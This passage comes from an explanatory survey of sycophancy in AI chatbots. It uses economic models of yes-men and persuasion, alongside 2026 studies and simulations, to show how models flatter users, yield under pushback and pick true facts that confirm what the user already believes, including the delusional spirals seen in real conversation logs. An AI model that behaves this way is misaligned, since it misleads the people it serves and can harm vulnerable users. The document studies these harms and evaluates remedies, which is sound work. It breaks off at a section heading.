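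The proof requires a separate processor for each manager's report, because a single assistant that handled both might gain by altering them together. Forwarding reports unchanged is also not always best for the firm. In one case where the managers might favour opposite directions and coordination matters a great deal, selective forwarding reduced the firm's loss by a further 2 percent. The assistant achieved this by telling managers more about the forecast after they had reported, without concealing anything they had said. When both managers agreed with the firm on direction, the gain in a typical case was about 0.02 percent.

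The timing matters because a discouraging forecast can make a manager misreport. Suppose the forecast is equally likely to average 0.5 or 1.5, and a manager who wants a weaker response will report honestly only if it is at least 1. If the assistant announces the forecast first, the manager will misreport half the time. A manager who reports first has to weigh both possibilities, and in the paper's example honesty is then the better choice.

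The result gives little reassurance about sycophantic models, because the assistant's honesty follows from the goals it is assumed to have. An assistant that earned approval for pleasing the recipient would not share the firm's loss from a misleading message, so the proof would not apply to it. Even the honest assistant puts the firm first, and when coordination matters less, the firm's best policy can leave the managers worse off than if they had talked to each other without the assistant.

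### Two separate routes

A developer could also stop relying on any one model. In *Robust communication on networks*, Laclau, Renou and Venel (2020) study when a sender and receiver can achieve through a network of intermediaries everything they could by talking directly, regardless of what the intermediaries want. If the two have no direct link, this is possible exactly when they are connected by two disjoint paths, meaning routes with no intermediary in common.

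If a single intermediary sits on every route between the sender and the receiver, it can always defeat them, even if they want exactly the same thing. It can work out what it would have passed on if the facts had been different and pass that on instead, and the receiver cannot tell the difference.

The proof that two paths are enough uses messages sent in both directions. In the simplest case, the sender and receiver are each linked to two intermediaries, A and B, which are not linked to each other.

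1. The sender gives A and B the same message.
2. In each of the next five rounds, A and B each repeat the message to both the sender and the receiver, along with a new random number that serves as a key.
3. If A sends a false message, the sender reports this in the next round and quotes A's key from the false message. B passes the report on to the receiver. A does the same if B sends a false message.
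4. The receiver accepts any message that A and B both send in the same round. Otherwise the receiver accepts a message that one of them has sent three times, unless the other has by then relayed a report quoting the key from the first of the three.

The method assumes that at most one party misbehaves in any round, though it can be a different party each time. If A lies three times, the sender and B must be behaving in those rounds, so the report reaches the receiver in time. If A is truthful, B cannot invent a convincing report, because B has never seen A's key. With five rounds, at least one of A and B must send the true message three times, unless they agree in some round and the process ends sooner.

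Longer paths require more rounds of communication. With two intermediaries on each path, the general method takes 28 rounds. But two paths can achieve more than direct conversation. In the slides for *Communication on Networks and Strong Reliability* (2022), the same economists show that two paths can reproduce anything a neutral mediator could achieve, including the benefits of added noise.

Two chatbots working side by side would probably not meet the conditions. If training made both sycophantic, both are likely to praise the same flawed plan in the same round, and the receiver, whose rule treats agreement as proof, would accept the praise as correct. The method also needs a sender that knows the right verdict and sees each model's output, but nobody at the developer reads the user's plan. A separate checker would have to replace the sender, and if it could produce a reliable verdict,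 showing that verdict to the user would be much easier than exchanging 28 rounds of messages.

### A notice the model cannot edit

A notice displayed outside the chat is a direct link from developer to user. Laclau and colleagues point out that a direct link makes their problem trivial, since the sender can use it. But a notice can contain only what the developer knows when it appears.

A general warning, such as "This assistant often praises flawed plans", gives users no information about their own plans. It can turn naive users into informed ones, which helps if they were acting on worthless praise. If 30 in 100 plans are sound and the model praises everything, a user who heeds the warning doesn't launch and avoids the naive user's average loss of 0.1. If the model instead praises all the sound plans and 30 of the 70 flawed ones, the same warning doesn't change decisions, because an informed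 user would still launch after praise.

The warning could also change the model's incentive to flatter, but perhaps only if nearly everyone reads it. With linear approval, one naive user in 100 was enough to make the model praise every plan.

A notice about the particular plan can do much more, even if the checker behind it makes mistakes. Suppose the checker flags 80 percent of flawed plans and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. If 30 in 100 plans are sound, a user who launches only unflagged plans launches 27 sound ones and 14 flawed ones, for an average gain of 0.11, compared with 0.06 from the threshold model's advice. If 60 in 100 are sound, the notice is worth 0.09, while the model's advice was worth nothing. Informed users can always go by the notice alone, so what they read is worth at least this much to them, whatever the model writes.

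The model cannot edit the notice, but it can tell a naive user that the flag is a routine caution that doesn't apply to a plan this good. The developer also has to keep user ratings of the notices out of the checker's training. Otherwise, the checker will come under the same pressure to approve flawed plans as the model it was meant to bypass.

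## The yes-man: a model that reports what the user already believes

The earlier models gained approval by raising users' hopes. A yes-man gains it by agreeing with them, so it will tell a proud author that a plan is brilliant and an anxious author that the same plan is hopeless. Economists have studied this behaviour in employees.

### A worker judged against the boss's impression

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why workers conform without assuming that bosses enjoy flattery. A boss asks a worker to estimate some number, such as the value of a project. A careful investigation takes effort, which the boss has to encourage. If the boss never learns the true value, they can only compare the report with their own rough impression and pay more when the two are close. This encourages effort because a careful worker's estimate is usually closer to the truth, and therefore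 to the boss's impression. But it also gives the worker a reason to guess what the boss thinks and adjust the report toward it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much harm this can do. The worker's finding, f, equals the truth plus a random error with variance 1. The boss's impression, b, equals the truth plus an error with variance 2. The worker's hunch about the boss's impression, g, equals b plus an error with variance 3. The errors are all independent, and nobody knows anything else about the project.

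To earn the most, the worker reports their best guess of b. The finding f misses b with variance 1 + 2 = 3, and the hunch g also misses it with variance 3, so the best guess gives them equal weight and the report is (f + g)/2. In general, the weight on the hunch is

(V_f + V_b) / (V_f + V_b + V_g)

where each V is the variance of the corresponding error.

A boss who understands this can undo part of the shading by subtracting half of b and doubling the rest. But the boss doesn't know how far off the worker's hunch was, so that error remains, and the corrected finding has an error variance of 4 instead of 1. If the worker had a better hunch, with V_g = 1, the variance would be 10. A worker who knew exactly what the boss thought would repeat it, and the boss would learn nothing.

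Larger bonuses make this worse in two ways. A worker who dislikes misreporting may shade the report only slightly for a small bonus, but a large one outweighs the dislike. Bonuses also reward the worker for studying the boss's opinion, which is a waste from the boss's point of view, as *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out.

The firm therefore has to trade effort against honesty. Prendergast shows that the firm may do best to drop incentive pay altogether and accept less effort, and that decisions are likely to become more centralised.

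A user who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's verdict on a business plan is in the boss's position, with little but their own impression to judge the verdict by. The developer's equivalent of giving up incentive pay would be to stop training on user ratings for questions like this, where nobody can check the answer. The developer would then also lose whatever those ratings teach the model about being clear and useful.

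Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) later showed, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, that a well-designed contract can avoid this trade-off and get both full effort and a truthful report. In the illustration, the boss could ask the worker for f and g separately, combine them into a prediction of b, and pay the worker according to its accuracy. The worker could then earn no more by lying than by telling the truth, and the boss would get an undistorted f. A developer might try something similar by training a model to predict the user's rating in one output and give its own assessment in another.

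In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins study employees who compete for promotion. These employees become yes-men when the supervisor has a strong opinion and little information arrives afterwards. Most people who ask a model about a business plan they are proud of create the same conditions when they ask. In the promotion setting, the firm may respond by strengthening the incentives, which is the opposite of Prendergast's remedy, so his result on incentive pay doesn't apply to every kind of reward.

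### What agreement and objections are worth

A simpler example shows how sycophancy changes the meaning of an answer. A user has a yes-or-no question, such as whether a plan is sound, and leans toward the right answer with probability 0.6. The model's own assessment is right with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent of the user's. With probability s, the model ignores its assessment and agrees with the user. Otherwise, it reports its assessment.

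Out of 100 questions, the model and the user are both right on 54 and both wrong on 4. Only the model is right on 36, and only the user is right on 6. An honest model therefore agrees with the user 58 times and disagrees 42 times.

Every objection comes from an honest answer, so flattery can make objections rarer but can't change what they mean. After an objection, the user is wrong with probability 36/42, or 0.86, whatever s is. After agreement, the user is right with probability

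(0.54 + 0.06s) / (0.58 + 0.42s).

For the decision value, suppose the user gains 1 for acting on the right answer and 0 for acting on the wrong one.

| Chance s of automatic agreement | Objections per 100 questions | User wrong after an objection | User right after agreement | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 31.5 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
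| 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | – | 0.60 | 0 |

The decision value is 0.30 × (1 − s). It comes entirely from objections, because a user who hears agreement does what they would have done anyway. Agreement matters more to a user who acts only above a certain level of confidence. If that level is 80 percent, agreement is enough for them to act only if s is below about 0.28.

The model that followed the developer's design only some of the time also gave credible warnings. But unlike that model, a yes-man withholds good news from an author who wrongly thinks a good plan is hopeless, so the author may give it up.

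A naive user treats every agreement as honest. At s = 0.5, the model agrees with this user 79 percent of the time. Each time it agrees, the user feels 93 percent sure of being right, but is right in only 72 percent of these cases.

The example depends on the model knowing more than the user. If the model were right less often than the user, an informed user would keep their own answer even after an objection. The probabilities also depend on how often both are wrong on the same question. If that happened on 8 questions in 100 instead of 4, with the same accuracy as before, the user would be right with probability 0.88 when an honest model agreed and wrong with probability 0.94 when it objected.

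### How often real models give way

The agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine s, since an honest model in the example already agrees 58 percent of the time. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with no special persona prompt agreed with users 72 to 80 percent of the time. If its users and its own judgment were as accurate as in the example, s would be between 0.33 and 0.52, but other accuracies would give other values. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) adds that a shift toward the user's opinion is hard to interpret without knowing whether the user was right and what the model had answered first.

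A single value of s is also too simple. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions without revealing any opinion, then had a scripted user push a particular answer for three turns. If the question had a known answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The researchers excluded conversations in which the model already endorsed the user's answer at the start. With reasoning switched off, the models ended up adopting the user's answer in 1.3 percent of conversations about well-established facts, 30 percent about logic puzzles that take many clues to check, and 77 percent about personal choices. On personal choices, the rate ranged from 39 percent for Grok 4.3 to 99.5 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

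A business plan probably falls between the puzzle and the personal choice, which suggests a high s. The 77 percent isn't an error rate, though, because some of the choices may have been good.

On the hard puzzles, models gave way in 35.5 percent of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle and in 3.5 percent when they could. Agreement concentrated on questions the model can't answer does less damage than a constant s. Suppose the model in the example can work out the answer to 80 questions in 100 and can only toss a coin on the other 20, so it is again right 90 percent of the time. If it agrees with the user on just those 20, every objection it raises is correct. A user who follows its objections is right 92 times in 100, compared with 90 if the model reported its guesses, because the user's hunch is better than a coin toss. But the user can't tell this agreement from agreement the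 model has checked. If the model answered "I can't tell" instead, the user could still follow their hunch and wouldn't mistake the answer for confirmation.

More reasoning helps where the model can work out the answer. The two models that Yang and colleagues retested at maximum reasoning never gave way on the hard puzzles. But only one improved on personal choices: Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed 25 percent of them, down from 44 percent, while GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed about 90 percent.

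Models can also shift an answer toward the user's view without reversing it, as Prendergast's worker does. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured this with 349 claims and prompts written to sound anywhere from sceptical to convinced. AI judges estimated how strongly each prompt and each answer supported the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the answers' support against the prompts' support, both in log-odds. A score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's.

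In conversation, the leading models scored from about zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. Ordinary obedience doesn't explain the rise, because the researchers kept only tasks where the model should have questioned the claim. By analogy, an author who asks for help writing an investor pitch may get less resistance than one who asks whether the plan is sound.

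### Evidence chosen to fit the user's hypothesis

A yes-man can reinforce what the user already suspects without stating an opinion, by offering true examples that fit the suspicion and leaving out the rest. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a user who updates their beliefs correctly on such examples grows more confident without getting closer to the truth.

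Let h be a hypothesis and d a piece of evidence. The user applies Bayes' rule,

p(h | d) = p(d | h) · p(h) / p(d),

which is the right thing to do if d comes from the world. The sycophantic model instead picks evidence that would be typical if the user's stated hypothesis, h*, were true. In symbols, it draws d from p(d | h*). The user's hypothesis produces the evidence, and the evidence then supports the hypothesis.

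Each piece of evidence changes the log-odds of h* against a rival hypothesis h by ln[p(d | h*) / p(d | h)]. Averaged over the evidence the model picks, the change is

Σ_d p(d | h*) · ln[p(d | h*) / p(d | h)].

This is the KL divergence, which the training formula used to measure distance from the base policy. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the two hypotheses predict different evidence. The user therefore becomes more confident on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

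Now take a whole population of users who share the same prior and state hypotheses in proportion to it. Their average belief in h after one piece of evidence is

Σ_h* p(h*) · Σ_d p(d | h*) · p(h | d) = Σ_d p(d) · p(h | d) = p(h).

The population as a whole ends up where it started.

Suppose 100 authors each give their plan a 0.3 chance of being sound. Thirty tell the model they have a feeling their plan is sound, and 70 say they suspect theirs is flawed. These feelings are unrelated to the facts. The model then tells each author one market fact, which is favourable 80 percent of the time for the first group and 20 percent for the second. The authors think these facts are typical, and that sound plans produce favourable facts 80 percent of the time and flawed plans 20 percent. A favourable fact raises an author's belief to 0.63, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.10. The first group's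 average belief rises to 0.52 and the second group's falls to 0.20, while the overall average stays at 0.30.

The groups' beliefs move further apart as evidence accumulates. Out of five facts, a hopeful author typically receives four favourable and one unfavourable, which raises the author's belief from 0.3 to 0.96. Eventually the 30 hopeful authors are nearly certain that their plans are sound, but only 9 of those plans are. If a sound plan returns 1 and each launch costs 0.4, the 30 launches lose an average of 0.03 per author across the whole population, so the authors would have done better without the model.

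Flattery also left informed users' average belief unchanged, but their individual beliefs diverged at least partly according to which plans were sound. With a yes-man, they diverge according to how each user felt. The average stays the same only because users state hypotheses in proportion to the prior. If all 100 authors were proud and said their plans were sound, the average would rise to 0.52 after one fact. In repeated conversations, users can state each firmer belief as the next hypothesis for the model to confirm.

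### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In Wason's puzzle, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to work out what it is. Many guess a narrow rule, such as "numbers that go up by two", and test it with sequences like 8, 10, 12. These sequences fit both the guess and many broader rules, so they can't show that the guess is too narrow.

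The hidden rule in this experiment was "even numbers", and participants got further examples from a chatbot under one of five conditions. In one, the researchers told the chatbot to confirm the rule the participant had in mind, and in another to contradict it. A third used GPT with no such instruction. In a fourth, participants saw random sequences of even numbers, which are unbiased evidence about the rule.

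Participants rated how likely their rule was to be correct, and the researchers compared the ratings from the first and third rounds.

| Condition | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Told to confirm | +9.5 |
| Unmodified GPT | +5.4 |
| Told to go against the participant's rule | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | −56.8 |

Only 5.9 percent of the people who used unmodified GPT found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random sequences. Participants who never found the rule became 10.5 points more confident with the confirming chatbot, while those whose chatbot contradicted them became 15.8 points less confident.

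Unmodified GPT was statistically indistinguishable from the chatbot told to confirm, both in how many people found the rule and in how confident they became. But the test for finding the rule counted any difference under 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is a loose standard when only 5.9 percent succeed. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from −3.4 to 8.2 points. The two chatbots were clearly similar compared with the random sequences, but one could still have been noticeably worse than the other.

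Random sequences helped mostly by showing people that they were wrong, since seven in ten still didn't find the rule. The comparison is also with people who saw unbiased evidence, so it doesn't show how people would have done working alone.

Like the "factual" bot described by Chandra and colleagues, the chatbot didn't have to lie to produce these results. But the experiment doesn't prove that the chatbot was seeking approval. Batista and Griffiths suggest that GPT may have taken a request for help as a request to verify the rule, or continued in line with what the user had said. The puzzle is also abstract, with little at stake, and people may find beliefs about their own business harder or easier to give up.

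### Withholding an opinion

*Why Yes Men* concludes from Prendergast's model that the boss should hide their opinion until the last possible moment. A worker who doesn't know what the boss thinks can do no better than report f. A chatbot user who asks before revealing their view, or never reveals it, gets the results in the top row of the agreement table. They lose nothing in that example, because they can still weigh the model's answer against their own.

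Hiding the boss's opinion does more harm when that opinion rests on facts the worker needs. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (De Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) studies a worker who benefits only if the firm's final estimate is close to the truth, and so has no reason to flatter. A manager who shares what she knows saves the worker from rediscovering it, but the worker may then make less effort because the estimate is already fairly good without it. She may therefore keep quiet. Workers expect this and hold back some effort even when a manager truthfully says she knows nothing, so a manager who could commit to a policy would share more often. A chatbot user can often avoid the dilemma by giving the model the facts, such as sales figures, but not the conclusion they drew from them.

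The most direct test of this advice is the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), which varied how users put the same content to a model. Models were much more sycophantic toward statements than toward questions. Sycophancy rose steadily with the certainty the user expressed, and it was higher when the user wrote in the first person. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* reports that rephrasing statements as questions reduced sycophancy by 24 percent, across 440 prompt variations and models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a useful gain for almost no effort, though most of the bias remains.

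Yang and colleagues also advise users to ask their question without stating a preferred answer. In their tests, 84 percent of the lasting concessions began right after the user's first push. Emotional appeals and fallacious arguments worked no better than plain repetition. The scripted user sounded fairly sure in every version, so the tests provide little evidence about tentative users and don't necessarily contradict the finding that certainty matters.

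Sometimes the user has already stated an opinion, or the model can guess it from the words "my plan". Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found that telling the model not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and could backfire. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in all six models they tested, and the models still responded to real evidence. Dubois and colleagues found that turning the user's statement into a question before the model answered it reduced sycophancy more reliably than a plain instruction did.

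The problem in the rule-discovery experiment was the selection of evidence, which none of these tests measured. A user who asks for "reasons this could work" has stated no opinion but has still given the model a hypothesis to confirm. For open questions, Yang and colleagues suggest asking for evidence and competing arguments, which at least prompts the model for examples for and against.

Real bosses often make their opinions plain to everyone below them, although the theory recommends hiding them. *Why Yes Men* suggests that they may want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. An author who plans to show the chatbot's verdict to an investor is in a similar position and has good reason to tell the model beforehand what verdict to give.

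## A simulated Bayesian user who talks to a sycophantic chatbot

The participants in Batista and Griffiths' experiment saw only a few rounds of biased examples. Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of 100 rounds with a user who reasons perfectly, and counted how often that user became nearly certain of something false, which they call delusional spiraling. The case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, partly motivated the work. He began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel chatbots have harmed them, has documented almost 300 such cases.

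The simulation also tests two remedies. A developer could make the chatbot say only true things, or a public campaign could warn users about sycophancy. Both reduce the number of false convictions, but even together they don't bring it down to the level seen with an impartial chatbot.

### One round of the conversation

The simulated user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is yes, and the user starts out 50 percent sure of it. Each round has four steps.

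1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous voices that view 70 percent of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts, like two headlines from the day's news. Each one independently supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot picks a reply. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives the reply that most raises the user's belief in the opinion they just voiced. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of its two facts at random.
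4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round starts from there.

These rules don't favour the falsehood. The bot confirms whatever the user said last, so any lasting false belief comes from the back-and-forth between the two.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a failure if the user ever reached 99 percent confidence in the falsehood. As a rough estimate for real chatbots, they cite a 2025 measurement by Fanous and colleagues, who found rates between 50 and 70 percent for a range of leading models.

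### A naive user and a bot that invents facts

A naive user assumes that every reply comes from an impartial bot, so each reply that supports the falsehood multiplies the user's odds on it by 3/2, and each reply that supports the truth multiplies them by 2/3. Starting from even odds, the user reaches 99 percent confidence in the falsehood once the replies supporting it outnumber those supporting the truth by 12. If the bot really is impartial, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)¹², or 0.8 percent.

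The failure rate rises to 0.5 if the bot always flatters and may invent facts. Its replies then contain no information about vaccines, so the user is equally likely to end up certain of the truth or of the falsehood. The first opinion the user voices strongly affects which one they end up believing, but by the model's rules, about one user in four ends up certain of the opposite. Even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1, failures were significantly more common than with an impartial bot.

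A chatbot that made up replies would cause some of this harm even without sycophancy. To separate the two causes, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invents replies at random, regardless of what the user said. When all its replies were random, a naive user reached false certainty in about 23 percent of conversations. The sycophantic bot did significantly more damage at every rate above zero, because a flattering reply that misleads the user makes them more likely to repeat the falsehood and hear it confirmed, whereas a random reply has no effect on the next one.

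### Why selected truths are enough

Chandra and colleagues call a bot that flatters without lying a factual sycophant. It can only choose which of its two facts to report, but this choice greatly changes what the user hears. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses "factual sycophancy" differently, to mean endorsing a false claim because the user seems to believe it.

| Type of reply | Chance it supports the falsehood, if the user voiced the truth | Chance it supports the falsehood, if the user voiced the falsehood |
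|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Sycophantic, may invent | 0 | 1 |

The 0.64 is the chance that at least one of the two facts supports the falsehood (1 − 0.6²). If the falsehood were true, an impartial bot would support it only 60 percent of the time. A user who keeps voicing the falsehood to a factual sycophant therefore hears support for it slightly more often than they would from an impartial bot if they were right.

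An undecided user still tends to move toward the truth, even if the bot always flatters. But once the user is more than about 71 percent sure of the falsehood, they tend to move further toward it. Three more misleading replies than accurate ones are enough to push an undecided user past that point.

In the simulation, the factual bot misled naive users less often than the inventing bot, but its failure rate rose with the sycophancy rate and was significantly above the baseline at a sycophancy rate of 0.1. Under the model's rules, a fully sycophantic factual bot can have a failure rate of at most about 15 percent, compared with 50 percent for the inventing bot. A developer's rule of "say only true things" is therefore worth having.

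However, the rule protects the user only when the bot has few facts to choose from. With five facts instead of two, the chance that at least one supports the falsehood is 92 percent, and with ten it is 99 percent. A real chatbot can draw on far more than ten true facts about vaccines, or about the market for a business plan, so it might mislead a naive user almost as easily with true facts as with made-up ones.

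The number of facts also affects how much sycophancy a developer can tolerate. If a naive user is already almost certain of the falsehood, replies from a bot that may invent facts strengthen that belief on average once the sycophancy rate exceeds 1/6. If the bot has to choose among true facts, the limit is 0.42 with two facts and 0.19 with five. With five facts, cutting the rate from 0.6 to 0.3 would therefore still leave the bot's replies strengthening the false belief on average.

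A better rule, modeled on the impartial bot, may be to report a fair sample of the facts, but this is harder to enforce. Chandra and colleagues compare their factual bot to a chatbot that looks up sources and cites them. Anyone can check such a chatbot's claims against its citations, but to catch unfair selection, a checker would also need to know what the chatbot left out.

### What a warning does for an ideal user

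The informed user in the simulation knows exactly how the bot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters. They first treat every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then use the replies to learn about both the bot and the vaccines.

| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Bot may invent facts | Failures significantly above baseline from π = 0.1, reaching 0.5 at π = 1 | Far fewer failures; significantly above baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, declining from about 0.6 |
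| Bot reports only true facts | Fewer failures than with invention, but significantly above baseline from π = 0.1 | Fewer failures than for naive users, but significantly above baseline from π = 0.2 and rising with π |

An inventing bot misleads informed users most often when it flatters only some of the time. Suppose a user keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous, and the bot agrees 70 percent of the time. The user could be wrong and the bot flattering in half of its replies, or the user could be right and the bot flattering in only a quarter of them. The bot would agree exactly 70 percent of the time in both cases, so more replies to the same opinion could not help the user tell them apart. If the bot agreed every time, it would have to be flattering every time whether the user was right or wrong, so the user would ignore it.

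Voicing the opposite opinion helps the user tell the two explanations apart. A user who says that vaccines are safe would hear agreement 80 percent of the time under the first explanation and 55 percent under the second. But users voice the opposite opinion less often as they grow more confident, which is when they most need to test the bot.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) recommends running this test deliberately. The user starts several separate conversations from a neutral position, then leans slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest. If the bot's evidence favors whichever side the user leans toward, the bot may be sycophantic.

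The factual bot caused more failures among informed users than the inventing one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts leaves fainter statistical traces than inventing them, and the arithmetic supports this. A fully sycophantic factual bot agrees with the falsehood 64 percent of the time. A user who was right would get the same rate of agreement from a bot that flattered in only one reply in six. The most biased factual bot can therefore look almost honest to someone who never voices the other view.

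Informed users can still learn more from a factual bot than from one that lies. They learn nothing from a bot that always invents its replies, so their belief stays near 50 percent. A factual bot that always flatters reports an unwelcome fact only when both of its facts are unwelcome. A user who knew this for certain would multiply the odds by 2.25 after such a reply, instead of 1.5, and would on average learn faster than from an impartial bot. The harm comes from not knowing how biased the bot is. A warning that gave the actual sycophancy rate would therefore help these users more than one that said the bot "may" be sycophantic, although a real model's rate varies widely with the question.

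### How large the remaining risk is

Chandra and colleagues compare their informed user to the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. The prosecutor only had to raise the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.5, but a failure here requires raising the user's from 0.5 to 0.99. By the same calculation, at most one in 99 conversations can fail, so the remaining risk is small.

This limit holds however long the conversation lasts. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives the general version, a "universal bound" on the chance that misleading evidence ever reaches a given strength, which matters in medical trials where researchers check the data repeatedly. For the informed user, the limit applies to the failure rate averaged over all the sycophancy rates they consider possible, so the failure rate at a particular π could exceed it.

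Ideal reasoners remain vulnerable, but they become certain of the falsehood in at most about 1 percent of conversations, averaged over those rates. Anyone who acts on 99 percent confidence will make some such errors, because people who are 99 percent sure should be wrong one time in 100. Sycophancy makes these errors more common than they would be with an impartial bot. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a slight increase is dangerous at scale, and they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people.

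Real warnings are unlikely to work this well, because the simulated user has a perfect description of the bot's strategy and never makes an error in updating. The simulated warning is best read as an upper limit on what a warning could achieve. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiraling. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on 2,610 people and found that explicit labels lowered trust in the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence.

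### What the simulation leaves out

Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, though they tried to keep them plausible. They report that making the user more confident in the truth at the start, or using a stricter standard for failure, lowers all the failure rates but leaves the pattern across conditions the same. The rates are therefore weak evidence about real users. How often people spiral with today's chatbots remains an open question, as The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out.

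The bot is also less strategic than it could be, because it always picks the reply that would best persuade a naive user, even when it faces an informed one. This probably matters little when each reply can only support one side, because the reply that persuades a naive user will usually persuade an informed one too. But a bot that planned several rounds ahead could criticise the user now and then to appear impartial. If informed users did not expect this tactic, their assumptions about the bot would be wrong, and the limit of one failure in 99 would no longer apply.

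The simulated user has no other source of information, which probably exaggerates the danger for people who read the news or talk to friends. Suppose a naive user is almost certain of the falsehood and hears only from a fully sycophantic factual bot. Every 100 replies give the falsehood a lead of 28. A hundred facts drawn fairly from elsewhere would give the truth a lead of only 20, but 200 would give it a lead of 40, so two outside facts for every reply would turn this user back toward the truth. Someone deep in a spiral may not get them, as when Torres cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

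Ghosh and colleagues add evidence from cited sources to a related model, in which belief changes continuously. The user tends to return to a moderate view, and sycophancy counteracts this with strength a, the product of how strongly the assistant echoes the user and how strongly the user responds to flattery. If a is below a critical value, the user's scepticism is enough to bring them back to the moderate view. Above that value, the moderate view becomes unstable, and the user settles into one of two firm opinions. In a symmetric case where the critical value is 1, setting a to 2 leaves the user about 90 percent sure of one side or the other.

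Strong evidence can reverse a false opinion in this model, but weak evidence only makes the user a little less sure. In the same example, the false opinion remains stable until the authenticity of the evidence, multiplied by the weight the user gives it, exceeds about 0.9. The evidence comes through the sources the assistant cites, so an assistant that cherry-picks true sources can make the evidence part of the feedback loop. Ghosh and colleagues therefore advise checking where the information comes from. Their model is less useful for judging warnings, because it defines an informed user as someone who hardly responds to flattery. This assumes that the warning works, which Chandra and colleagues set out to test.

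The simulation also has no developer. It fixes the sycophancy rate, whereas in practice the rate depends on what the developer rewards and how hard it trains the chatbot. One way to add a developer is to treat the impartial reply as the developer's disclosure design, so that the sycophancy rate is the share of replies in which the chatbot ignores that design. This is much like the gap in compliance in the model adapted from Lipnowski and colleagues, except that the user there knew the compliance rate and the user here has to infer it during the conversation.

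### Evidence from real conversations

The simulation assumes that the user and the bot influence each other. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for this mutual influence in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label each message that endorsed a delusion, then tested whether earlier messages from each side helped predict later ones.

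A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one where the chatbot had no effect on the user. Users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots influenced users less strongly but for longer. This supports the simulation's basic assumption, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions, since some unmeasured factor could have influenced both the users and the chatbots. Most of the 19 people also came from a support group for those who felt harmed, so their logs can't be used to estimate how common such loops are.

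Chatbots in the logs that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep endorsing it. This was the largest accumulated influence in the logs, and it faded much more slowly than the user's influence on the chatbot. The simulation lacks this effect. Its bot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so a user who voices a doubt may get support for it at once, whereas a real chatbot may keep repeating the delusion. In this respect the simulation may understate how hard it is to leave a spiral, and starting a new conversation without the old messages could help more than arguing in the existing one.

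Tests of chatbots have begun to cover long conversations as well. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that encourage emotional attachment, cites the simulation's result as a reason to measure how behaviour compounds over many turns. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals to test how other models behave when they continue the conversations. It found that current chatbots still show behaviours typical of such spirals.

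## Experiments with people: does advice that leans toward the user still inform?

Real users have some knowledge of their own, and a real chatbot can tell them things they don't know, so its advice might help them even if it leans toward them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with about 1,500 American adults, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included splitting savings between a safe account and a share fund, forecasting a company's earnings, working out a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Most of the decisions carried real payments.

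### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

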